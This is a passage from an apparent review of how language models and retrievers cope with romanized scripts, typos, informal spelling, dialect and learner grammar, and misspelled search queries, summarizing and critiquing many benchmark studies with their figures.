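| Latin messages translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Latin messages rewritten in native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

People who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. Latin letters still lowered the scores of five models by 5.4 points on average.

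Khullar and colleagues estimate that the difference could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the organization's users. Judging by the results for the four best models, few of these would be missed emergencies. The models recognized 66.8% of emergencies in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters, and they labelled fewer emergencies as harmless in Latin letters (15.3% against 21.2%). The largest change was in the share of harmless messages labelled too vague, which rose from 12.8% in native script to 25.2% in Latin letters.

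The reason for the errors depended on the language. When Qwen3-32B misjudged translated prompts in Latin letters, another model checked its reasoning for signs that it had understood them, and found such signs in 92% of the Hindi errors but only 31% of the Telugu ones. Even on prompts that it understood in both scripts, Qwen3-32B scored higher in native script (74.8) than in Latin letters (70.9).

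Rewriting every message can be unsafe. When GPT-4o had to convert each Latin-script message to native script and reason about it before answering, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it did this only for messages it had first labelled too vague, the share rose to 69.3%.

### Conflicting results for Bangla

*5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 online sentences in five dialects of Bangla and tested seven models on them in both Bangla and Latin script. When the models translated the sentences into English without examples, Gemini 3 Flash's BLEU score fell from 46.4 in Bangla script to 40.1 in Latin script, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 38.0 to 24.6.

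In Jawad and colleagues' tests with step-by-step reasoning, five of the seven models had higher BLEU scores with Latin letters than with Bangla script, including Claude Haiku 4.5, at 32.5 against 25.4. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that Latin script is consistently worse. The reasoning steps included transliteration, which may have helped the models recover the words. The steps also lowered several scores for Bangla script, which accounts for part of the reversal. The researchers report that Bangla script did better on two other measures in all 19 comparisons.

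The training results are also hard to interpret. After training on 160 examples per dialect, four open models still did worse with Latin letters, but the reported gap is exactly 12.0 BLEU points for all four. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may reflect an error in the table.

Jawad and colleagues investigated why performance drops when Bangla is written in Latin letters by converting the Latin text back to Bangla script with fixed rules. On a measure based on shared character sequences, Gemini scored 62.1 on the original Bangla text, 57.8 on the Latin version and 55.6 on the converted text. The researchers conclude that Latin spelling permanently removes distinctions, because several Bangla sounds share a Latin letter.

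That is true of the individual letters, but a fixed rule can't use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. GPT-4o can use that context, and its rewriting recovered most of the lost score in Khullar and colleagues' test. Text in dialects may be harder to recover, because models were trained on less of it than of the languages in that test.

### When Latin letters help

Writing a language in Latin letters can help when a tokenizer splits its native script into very small pieces. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes RomanSetu, a method that converts text into Latin letters for models trained mainly on English. The converted text needed two to four times fewer tokens, and the models did as well as with native scripts on a range of tasks.

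However, fewer tokens don't guarantee better results. The Latin versions of Jawad and colleagues' sentences tended to need fewer tokens than the Bangla ones, but without the reasoning steps, most models translated them worse. RomanSetu converts text systematically, whereas people romanize the same word in different ways.

How well a model knows the language also matters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that models translated Russian nearly as well in Latin letters as in Cyrillic. For Hindi, even in the best case, Latin letters lowered the translation score from 0.76 to 0.53.

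When Altıntaş and colleagues wrote their Chinese questions in pinyin, the official Latin spelling of Mandarin, accuracy fell by 60% without tone marks and by 49% with them, so the marks seem to have helped here. For Farsi questions in Latin letters, accuracy fell by 55%. After these drops, the models averaged about 35% to 45% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They had trained on only about 100 billion tokens of filtered text, which probably contained little pinyin or Latin-script Farsi.

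### Typos in different languages

Ordinary typos also lower model performance more in some languages than in others. Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, their keyboard-based typo generator, to compare eight languages. The table shows the relative change in score at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
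| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script. This fits Gemma's results for English, German, French, Hindi and Bengali. It doesn't fit Qwen's English result, since Qwen's performance dropped less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English.

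Gemma and OLMo had their largest losses in Russian, which is common online, so data volume can't explain those losses. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain them either, because Greek also has its own alphabet and Gemma lost nothing there. Qwen lost little in Russian, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

Part of the difference between Russian and Greek may come from the tasks. Typos hurt performance most on the arithmetic problems, which count towards the Russian average but have no Greek version. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen's performance also tended to drop more in Russian than in English, French or German when there were many typos.

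Altıntaş and colleagues' models are a better test of data volume, because the group trained them on the same number of tokens in every language except English. The next table shows the average relative drops for the 14 models. The group didn't test other typos in Farsi.

| Language | Script | Training tokens | Wrong keys | Other typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 40 billion | 18% | 15% |
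| Italian | Latin | 15 billion | 18% | 23% |
| Turkish | Latin | 15 billion | 24% | 17% |
| Farsi | Arabic | 15 billion | 26% | – |

With wrong-key typos, Italian did as well as English on much less data, and Turkish lost nearly as much as Farsi despite its Latin script. Italian did worse than Turkish with other typos. The small number of questions makes this order uncertain.

The tokenizer made at least as much difference as the language. For wrong keys in Turkish, the drop ranged from 13% with ByT5's and GPT-4o's tokenizers to 34% with BLOOM's. But the number of tokens per word didn't predict performance, so a tokenizer that splits words less isn't necessarily more robust.

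The effects of data volume, script and tokenization are hard to separate because languages with less text online often have their own script, and tokenizers learn fewer whole words from them. The Russian results rule out any explanation based on data volume alone, but they don't show whether Gemma's difficulty comes from its tokenizer or its training.

Kazakh combines several of these problems. It builds long words from many suffixes, and it is moving from Cyrillic to Latin script. *KazByte* (Akylzhanov, 2026) gives the example of a verb form meaning "from your act of running", which Qwen's tokenizer splits into 10 to 12 tokens.

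KazByte would replace Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer with a small network that groups bytes into patches, as the Byte Latent Transformer does. The network would first learn to pass its patches to the unchanged model, then stay fixed while Qwen's attention layers trained on Kazakh text. Akylzhanov predicts that the modified model will match or beat the original on Kazakh tests, but the paper has no results yet. The plan includes a comparison of Cyrillic and Latin Kazakh but no test with typos. Bao and colleagues' models became less robust to noise when converted to bytes, so better scores on Kazakh tests wouldn't show that KazByte handles misspellings better.

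## Informal spelling, slang and learners' grammar

Someone who types "sooo tired, c u tmrw" probably chose those spellings, and a friend can tell from them that the writer is relaxed. "Finna" comes from "fixing to" and means "about to" in African American English, but replacing "finna" with "about to" makes the writer sound like a different person. New slang can be harder for a model, because the word or its meaning may not have existed when the model was trained.

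*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) compared how people and language models judge informal spellings. Both were given pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "Not sure but nvr mind" and the same tweet with "never". They rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and guessed the writer's age. Their ratings generally correlated strongly, although the spread differed and the match was closer for some types of spelling than for others. So models respond to the tone of a spelling as well as to the word it stands for, and standardizing the text first would remove that tone.

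### Lexical normalization

Lexical normalization means rewriting non-standard words in their standard spelling. Researchers worked on it because language tools trained on edited text did badly on tweets. *Shared Tasks of the 2015 Workshop on Noisy User-generated Text* (Baldwin, Kim and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest, known as W-NUT, in which programs normalized English tweets. The organizers point out that people disagree about whether "footie", "y'all" and "youse" are standard words, so they used a dictionary of 165,458 entries to decide.

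van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *MultiLexNorm*, extended the task to twelve languages and language mixtures. The table shows one of their English examples.

| Input | u | hve | to | let | ppl | decide | what | dey | want | to | do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | you | have | to | let | people | decide | what | they | want | to | do |

Four of the eleven words need changing. Suppose a program corrects "u", "hve" and "ppl", misses "dey" and turns "let" into "late". Three of its four changes are right, so its precision is 75%. It also made three of the four changes needed, so its recall is 75%. The 2015 contest scored programs on these two measures, and the winner had 90.6% precision and 78.7% recall.

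MultiLexNorm uses a single score,

error reduction rate = (accuracy − accuracy with no changes) / (1 − accuracy with no changes).

The program got 9 of the 11 words right, and leaving the line alone would have got 7 right. Its score is therefore (9/11 − 7/11)/(4/11), or 50%. This equals the number of words it fixed minus the number it damaged, divided by the number that needed fixing. A program that damages more words than it fixes has a negative score.

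| System | Average of 12 datasets | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every word alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the most common replacement in the training data | 38.4% | 64.9% | 16.8% |
| MoNoise, the best earlier system | 49.0% | 74.4% | 21.8% |
| ÚFAL, the winner | 67.3% | 75.6% | 47.5% |

The winner built on ByT5, Google's byte-level model. In English, though, a simple list of replacements achieved most of the same improvement, because a few non-standard spellings are very common. In the 2015 tweets, "u", "lol" and "im" made up about a fifth of all non-standard words.

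Normalization can also make text much worse. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with only about 1.5 million parameters on between one and twelve of the MultiLexNorm datasets. The model scored −85% when trained on Spanish alone, probably because the Spanish training text contained only about 550 changed words. Across the ten datasets where the model was useful, its average score peaked at 32% with training on two of them and fell to 19% with training on all twelve.

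### Whether it helps to normalize first

Van der Goot and colleagues also tested whether a parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, parsed normalized tweets more accurately after being trained on standard text. The table shows the percentage of words it linked correctly in three collections of English tweets. The first collection includes African American English, and the second consists of tweets chosen because they needed normalizing.

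| Text given to the parser | Includes African American English | Chosen for non-standard words | Tweebank2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| Normalized by the winning system | 62.7 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| Normalized by people | – | 60.8 | 60.4 |

Normalization helped when many words needed it. In the second collection, people had normalized 31% of the words, and the winning system raised the parser's score by 4.9 points. In Tweebank2 they had normalized only 1%, and the same system made the parser slightly worse. Even with perfect spelling, the parser scored far below the 79% it averaged on standard text in four languages. Much of the difficulty of parsing tweets must therefore come from something other than spelling, such as their grammar or missing words.

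Large language models need this help less, because their training data already contain plenty of informal text. In the translation tests, correcting Reddit posts before translating them made the translations worse. Peters and Martins also calculated the most that correction could have achieved. They translated each post and two corrected versions of it, then kept whichever translation scored best against a human translation. This raised GPT-3.5's score only from 81.3 to 82.2, and a real system would have no human translation to guide the choice.

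Language models aren't especially good at doing the normalizing, either. In *MultiLexNorm++*, Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese to the benchmark. Just asking a language model to normalize the text worked poorly, so they built a system in which a smaller model flagged words that needed changing, a list supplied familiar replacements, and a language model handled the rest using eight examples. With GPT-4o, this system averaged 53.5%, almost the same as a retrained version of the 2021 winner (53.6%). In Korean it scored −8.7%, while the list of replacements alone scored 6.4%. GPT-4o may have understood the posts despite these scores, because a correct interpretation can still lead to a different standard form from the one the annotators chose.

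Normalization also assumes that there is a standard to return to. Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation is the Norm*, give the example of Luxembourgish, which has an official spelling, last updated in 2019, but schools don't teach it systematically and most people know little of the rules. They trained two BERT-type models on eight classification tasks and found large differences in performance between text close to the standard and text with a lot of variation. Training on both versions of the text improved the results. For a language like this, training models on several spellings makes more sense than normalizing them.

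Lutgen and colleagues also object that normalizing erases social meaning, such as signs of where a writer comes from or which group they identify with. It can change the literal meaning too. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, whereas "she is working" describes what she is doing now. If a model "corrects" the first sentence to the second, it changes the meaning, and the result looks so normal that readers have no reason to question it. The same could happen to a novelist's dialogue or a quotation from an interview. Buaphet and colleagues found that changing words that should have been left alone was the second most common type of error, even though their system had a separate step to prevent it.

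### Unknown words and unfamiliar grammar

Informal text can be difficult for a model because of unfamiliar words or unfamiliar grammar. An Indonesian comment in MultiLexNorm++ contains "smg ku cpt nyusul", meaning "I hope I can catch up soon". A reader has to know, or work out, that "smg" is "semoga" and "cpt" is "cepat". The words in "there's 66 fishs in the tank" are easy to recognize, and only the grammar is non-standard.

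In a study of unknown words, Buaphet and colleagues examined 178 informal words in Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian. GPT-4o's remaining errors were mainly with misspellings and with foreign words spelled as they sound, while Qwen2.5 was relatively good at abbreviations and shortened words. The models sometimes refused to answer or ignored the instruction, and the researchers suspect that the informal words confused them. This is only indirect evidence about slang. Many slang words have no standard spelling to restore, and replacing "lol" with "laughing out loud" doesn't show whether the writer is amused, embarrassed or just being polite.

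Grammar is easier to test separately, because a program can change it and leave most of the words alone. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, rewrote the questions in six benchmarks in 18 dialects of English. They took the features of each dialect from an atlas compiled by 84 linguists, which records grammatical habits such as calling an object "she". GPT-4 turned each feature into a written guideline, and the rewriting then worked as follows:

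1. Gemma 2 27B checks whether the guideline for one feature applies to the sentence.
2. If it does, Gemma rewrites the sentence.
3. Llama 3.3 70B compares the two versions and rejects the new one if the meaning has changed.
4. The process repeats with the next feature, in random order.

The rules are instructions in English, and the language model that follows them can make mistakes. Each question contained about two features on average.

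Lee, Kim and colleagues used the same method to imitate learners' English. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the WinoGrande test, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence.

| Benchmark | Original | Average of 18 dialects | Basic learners' English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 97.5 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.4 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K | 96.1 | 94.0 | 76.7 |
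| WinoGrande | 91.1 | 79.4 | 44.6 |

Dialect grammar did little harm except on WinoGrande. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.0 in African American English and 91.4 in Newfoundland English, its lowest score for any dialect. These averages slightly understate the effect because about 30% of ARC questions had no place for any of the dialect features and stayed the same. They are also a poor guide to how models handle the actual writing of people who speak these dialects, since someone from Newfoundland would use local words as well as local grammar. Lee, Kim and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models gave more stereotyped or condescending replies to non-standard English, a problem that accuracy scores don't measure.

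The WinoGrande results look more like a problem with the test. All seven models averaged between 38% and 48% on basic learners' English, but a model that merely failed to understand the sentences should have got about half of the answers right by guessing. The rewriting may have damaged the gap or the words that the options refer to, or the models may have declined to choose. The paper's largest reported drop for learners' English, 46.3%, is about the size of Gemini's drop on this benchmark, so that figure is a poor guide to how much trouble learners' grammar causes.

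### Imitating learners' English

The learner versions involve more changes than the dialect ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues first replaced difficult words with simpler ones and removed questions that they couldn't simplify enough. The program then applied the other changes in random order, removing grammar that learners at a basic or intermediate level wouldn't be expected to know and adding errors associated with one of ten first languages. To find these errors, the researchers ran a grammar checker on learners' essays and looked for errors that were significantly more common among, say, Arabic speakers than among other learners at the same level.

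In one example, two changes turn the opening of a maths problem from "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". Most people could probably guess what it means, but the missing words express the comparison, which the model needs to solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues at Harvard combined this method with typos from MulTypo. They gave each model every question in four forms: clean, in learner-style English, with typos, and in learner-style English with typos added afterwards. The learner-style English was at the basic level and covered eight first languages. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K without typos.

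| Version of the question | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.8 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| French-informed | 87.4 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 65.5 |
| Mandarin-informed | 76.0 | 74.0 | 64.9 | 57.3 |
| Spanish-informed | 72.6 | 70.1 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Arabic-informed | 71.7 | 69.6 | 60.2 | 54.5 |

The Arabic-informed rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by more than four times as much as typos in 70% of the words, which had lowered it to 91.0. The labels refer to sets of rewriting instructions, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading them as descriptions of how Arabic or French speakers write.

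Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that models do worse with the English of learners whose first languages are rarer in training data or less similar to English. Neither explanation fits the Spanish results well. Spanish is common online and one of the easiest languages for English speakers to learn, but the version in Spanish speakers' English was nearly as hard for models as the one in Arabic speakers' English.

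### Typos and learners' grammar together

To see whether the two kinds of change add up, Liu and colleagues calculated an interaction score,

δ = (loss from learner-style English + loss from typos) − loss from both together.

The combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses if δ is zero, is smaller if δ is positive, and is larger if δ is negative. The next table shows the calculation of δ for two models on GSM8K at a typo rate of 0.7, in percentage points.

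| Model and version | Learner-style only | Typos only | Sum | Both together | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Arabic-informed | 25.1 | 5.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, French-informed | 9.4 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 16.1 | −0.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Arabic-informed | 22.4 | 18.8 | 41.2 | 39.7 | +1.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, French-informed | 11.4 | 18.8 | 30.2 | 29.2 | +1.0 |

In all four cases, learner-style English and typos together lowered the score more than either did alone, and the combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses. The other GSM8K results were similar, except that adding light typos to learner-style English raised the score by a fraction of a point in two cases. Across the 96 combinations of model, first language and typo rate, the combined loss differed from the sum by at most about 4 points.

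The pattern was less regular on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B's combined loss averaged 11 points less than the sum of the separate losses. That may partly reflect the scoring, since a model whose accuracy is already near chance can't fall much further. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares replies, the combined loss was slightly larger than the sum for all four models.

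Learner-style English and typos also affect different tasks. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows exact instructions, learner-style English lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate by only 0.6 points, while heavy typos lowered it by 19.2. Changing the grammar probably leaves more of the required keywords intact than adding typos does. In conversations, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 4.40 to 3.93 out of 5 with learner-style English and to 4.18 with heavy typos. However, the judge overrated replies to clean prompts but scored replies to learner-style prompts about as people did, which could account for much of the drop with learner-style English.

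### How much of the loss is missing information

The main weakness of these results is that the rewriting often damages the question. Liu and colleagues had team members compare 360 rewritten prompts with the originals. Depending on the first language, only 60.0% to 73.3% kept both the overall meaning and the information needed for the task. By the same standard, light typos had left 88.3% of prompts intact. Because about a third of the rewritten prompts lost something essential, we mostly can't tell from a lower score whether a model has trouble with learners' grammar.

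Lee, Kim and colleagues had reported better results from their own check, in which 88% of 150 rewrites followed the guideline and kept the meaning. Their other check helps explain the difference. People agreed that the meaning was kept in only 83.6% of the rewrites that Llama 3.3 70B had accepted. If errors are independent, about 70% of questions would keep their meaning after two such changes (0.836²) and 58% after three. The latter figure is close to the range that Liu and colleagues found.

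Averaged over the eight first languages, learner-style rewriting lowered the four models' GSM8K scores by 19 to 22 points, with GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-3-8B losing almost the same amount. Heavy typos had lowered the small models' scores about three times as much as the large models' scores. If unusual grammar were the main difficulty, GPT-5.2 would probably have coped better here too. The similar losses also suggest that facts are missing from the rewritten problems, which a stronger model can do little to recover.

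Lee, Kim and colleagues' results show a similar ceiling. Their seven models solved 91% to 96% of the clean GSM8K problems but only 65% to 71% of the basic Arabic-informed versions. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 71.7% in the Harvard tests. The ceiling also undermines their suggestion that reasoning makes models more robust, at least on this benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, lost fewer points than Llama 3.3 70B on basic learners' English, but it started 5 points lower, and both scored about 76% in the end.

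### What real learners might do differently

Both sets of tests used benchmark questions rewritten by a program, so they don't show how much accuracy models lose on questions written by real learners. That loss is probably smaller. The error patterns came from real essays, but the program applies each pattern wherever the guideline allows, while a learner may drop a preposition only some of the time. Learners also know what they want to ask, so they can rephrase what they find hard to write. Someone who isn't sure how to write "twice as many cars as Robert" can write "Robert has 10 cars, Joe has 20", which is simple and clear. The program instead starts from a fluent speaker's sentence and removes parts of it.

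Real prompts could also be harder in ways that the rewriting doesn't imitate. A learner may choose a wrong word that makes sense in the sentence, translate an idiom literally or switch to another language halfway through. Liu and colleagues recommend collecting natural prompts with the writers' consent. To measure the loss, researchers would also need a corrected version of each prompt, preferably checked by the original writer, since nobody else can be certain of the intended meaning.

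## Search and retrieval with misspelled queries

Search queries are short, so a single typo can corrupt much of the text. Queries in MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, average about six words. A chatbot that answers from a set of documents has the same problem, because it must first find the right passage.

### Keyword search and dense retrieval

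Keyword search looks for passages that contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Its standard method is BM25. A simplified version of the weight is

weight = ln(number of passages / number of passages containing the word).

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 passages contain "sydney" and 200 contain "climate". The weights are then 4.6 and 1.6, so a passage with both words scores 6.2. One MS MARCO user typed "sydeny climate". If no passage contains "sydeny", the best score is 1.6, and all 200 passages that mention the climate of anywhere share it. (The full formula also considers repeated words and the length of the passage.)

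Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector in advance and does the same to the query when it arrives. The system ranks passages by the dot product of the query's vector and each passage's vector, or by a similar measure. This lets it match "car" with "automobile", but a typo can move the query's vector towards the wrong passage. The following invented example uses two dimensions, while real models use hundreds or thousands.

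| Query | Query vector | Passage on Sydney's climate (0.8, 0.6) | Passage on Denver's climate (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sydney climate | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| sydeny climate | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.94 | 1.02 |

The passage about Denver now comes first.

### What a typo cost early dense retrievers

Early dense retrievers used BERT, which splits unknown words into familiar pieces, and this might help them handle typos. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) tested this by putting one typo into each of 6,980 MS MARCO queries and searching 8.8 million passages, in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*.

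The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, with 0 if it is outside the top ten. A re-ranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each passage and reorders the dense retriever's results.

| System | Clean | One typo | Relative drop |
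|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Dense retriever trained with typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| Re-ranker trained with typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

The typo removed most of the dense retriever's lead over keyword search. Swapping two neighbouring letters did as much harm as replacing one at random (54% each), although Hu and colleagues found swaps much less harmful in questions to language models. Which word contained the typo mattered more than the type of typo. The largest losses often came from typos in words that were essential to the query. Results improved for about 300 queries, generally because the typo fell on an unimportant word.

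A second paper by Zhuang and Zuccon, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (2022), traced the problem to the tokenizer. BERT has a single token for "information" but splits "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". About three quarters of the typos changed two or three tokens, in queries that averaged seven tokens. The more tokens changed, the further the query's vector moved and the more the ranking worsened.

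### Training a retriever to handle typos

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which produced the "trained with typos" rows above. Zhuang and Zuccon gave each training query a 50% chance of receiving a typo and left the correct passage unchanged. Before this training, the retriever didn't place the correct passage for "sydeny climate" in its top 1,000 results. Afterwards it ranked the passage 127th, still well below the first page of results.

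Self-teaching, the method in their 2022 paper, also teaches the retriever to rank passages for the misspelled query as it does for the clean one:

1. A program adds a typo to a training query.
2. The retriever scores the same list of passages for both versions.
3. A formula converts each set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Training penalizes the difference between the two sets, and separately rewards the retriever for finding the right passage with the clean query.

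The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the consistency loss described earlier, but it compares probabilities for passages instead of words:

penalty = sum over passages of P(typo) × ln(P(typo) / P(clean)),

where P(typo) and P(clean) are a passage's probabilities for the two versions of the query. If three passages get 80%, 15% and 5% with the clean query but 30%, 50% and 20% with the misspelled one, the penalty is about 0.58. The training holds the clean probabilities fixed in this step, so the misspelled query moves towards the clean one and not the other way round. Other researchers have added a contrastive loss on misspelled queries, according to *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023).

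A third remedy is to change the encoder. CharacterBERT, like the charCNN translation system, builds one vector for each word from its letters, so the misspelling "infromation" becomes one vector instead of four.

Zhuang and Zuccon tested these remedies on DL-Typo, a set of 60 misspelled queries typed into AOL's search engine, each paired with a human correction. They graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfect) and scored the rankings with nDCG@10. This measure is the sum of the first ten results' grades, with lower positions counting less, divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

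| System | Corrected query | Query as typed |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.527 | 0.212 |
| Dense retriever | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| With CharacterBERT | 0.716 | 0.297 |
| With augmentation | 0.737 | 0.408 |
| With self-teaching | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| With CharacterBERT and self-teaching | 0.706 | 0.473 |
| Rule-based spell-checker, then dense retriever | 0.700 | 0.475 |
| Bing's spell-checker, then dense retriever | 0.719 | 0.716 |

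Character-level input barely helped on its own, but it improved results when added to self-teaching. Together they recovered less than half of the loss from typos and slightly lowered the score on correctly spelled queries. On these figures, the combination is worth using if at least about 8% of queries contain typos.

The real typos lowered the ordinary dense retriever's score by 61%, compared with about 50% for synthetic typos on two other query sets. The larger drop may be due to the different queries rather than the real typos being more harmful.

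Bing's spell-checker did far better than any change to the retriever. It had learned from large amounts of web text and search activity, which are good evidence of what people tend to search for. A weaker spell-checker can make results worse. On clean MS MARCO queries, the rule-based checker lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.325 to 0.276 by changing words that were already right.

Search companies also have a source of training data in their users, who often retype a search that failed. *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) describes training on pairs of failed and successful queries from the same session, including rewordings as well as corrected spellings. This raised Hit@10, a measure of whether the right item is in the top ten, by 0.02.

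### Newer embedding models

Many newer retrievers are adapted language models with billions of parameters. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested several of them using Zhuang and Zuccon's method of adding one typo to each query. These are the results on MS MARCO, with nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Relative drop with a typo |
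|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 40.7 | about 42% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 38.4 | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | 7 to 8 billion | 43.7 to 46.0 | 6% to 12% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 31.4 | about 27% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 32.3 | about 27% |

The three general-purpose language models lost far less than the older Contriever. Even after a 12% drop, each would score above 38, while BM25 scored 21.8 on clean queries. So the early finding that a typo reduces dense retrieval almost to the level of keyword search no longer holds for the best models.

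Li and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of messy web text may explain the improvement, but they say their results don't establish this. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReasonEmbed, an 8-billion-parameter model also built on Qwen3, lost more than twice as much as the Qwen3 retriever. Its developers later tuned it for queries that need complex reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to typos in short queries.

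Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's score by 22% to 27%, a larger drop than a typo caused in the most robust models. But some of the synonyms damaged the question, such as one that turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* that a better retriever isn't always more robust. They used 6,516 product searches, some of which had errors modelled on the habits of individual Amazon reviewers, such as "lacseto-free" for "lactose-free".

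### Misspelled questions in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a misspelled question can cause errors at two stages. The search may return the wrong passages, and the language model that writes the answer (the generator) may misunderstand the question. Errors in the stored passages, such as "Liuva 11" for "Liuva II", are a separate problem.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, separated retrieval from generation. They put typos in 10% or 25% of the words in each question, then tested generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters when given no passages, only the correct passages, or whatever the search returned.

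When the generators were given the correct passages, they mostly recovered from the typos, especially at the 10% rate. Typos lowered their scores a lot when they had no passages. When a real search supplied the passages, the final scores depended largely on the quality of the search. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, typos therefore hurt the search more than the generator.

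The pattern also held for individual questions. With one combination of retriever and generator on Natural Questions, changes in the final score correlated at 0.35 to 0.40 with changes in the search results, but only at 0.03 to 0.06 with changes in the score on correct passages.

The next table shows the average share of relevant passages that the search placed in its top five results. BGE is a dense retriever, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

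| Questions and retriever | Clean | 10% typos | 25% typos | Relative drop at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 47% |
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 52% |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8% | 62.9% | 47.8% | 34% |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 41.9% | 31% |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 23% |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 34% |

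Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search is more robust to typos than dense retrieval. Measured as a share of the starting score, its loss was smaller only on HotpotQA, and only slightly. On Natural Questions, the keyword method, BM25, lost fewer points because it started with a much lower score.

In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired correct and misspelled questions with the passages that each version retrieved. Answers improved when either the generator or the search was given the correct spelling, and were best when both were. Misspelled questions must therefore make the generator's answers worse even when the search uses the correct spelling. The errors were fairly heavy, as each word had a 30% chance of being selected for one.

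Across six sets of questions, the standard system scored 41.8 when all the questions were clean, 38.0 when 20% had errors and 34.4 when 40% did. These averages understate the harm to a person who makes a typo, because most of the questions had no errors. If the clean questions kept their scores, the misspelled ones lost about 19 points on average (3.8/0.2), or nearly half.

### Having a language model rewrite the query

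A language model can correct a misspelled question before the search. Another method, HyDE, has the model write a made-up passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages like it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared these with two methods of their own. One trains the retriever on misspelled questions. The other adds a language model that they trained to correct the question using passages from a first search. If one of those passages contains an unusual name, the model can copy its spelling.

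| Method | All questions clean | 20% misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Question as typed | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| Language model corrects the question | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| HyDE | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Retriever trained on errors | 42.3 | 39.1 |
| The same retriever with the trained corrector | 42.3 | 40.2 |

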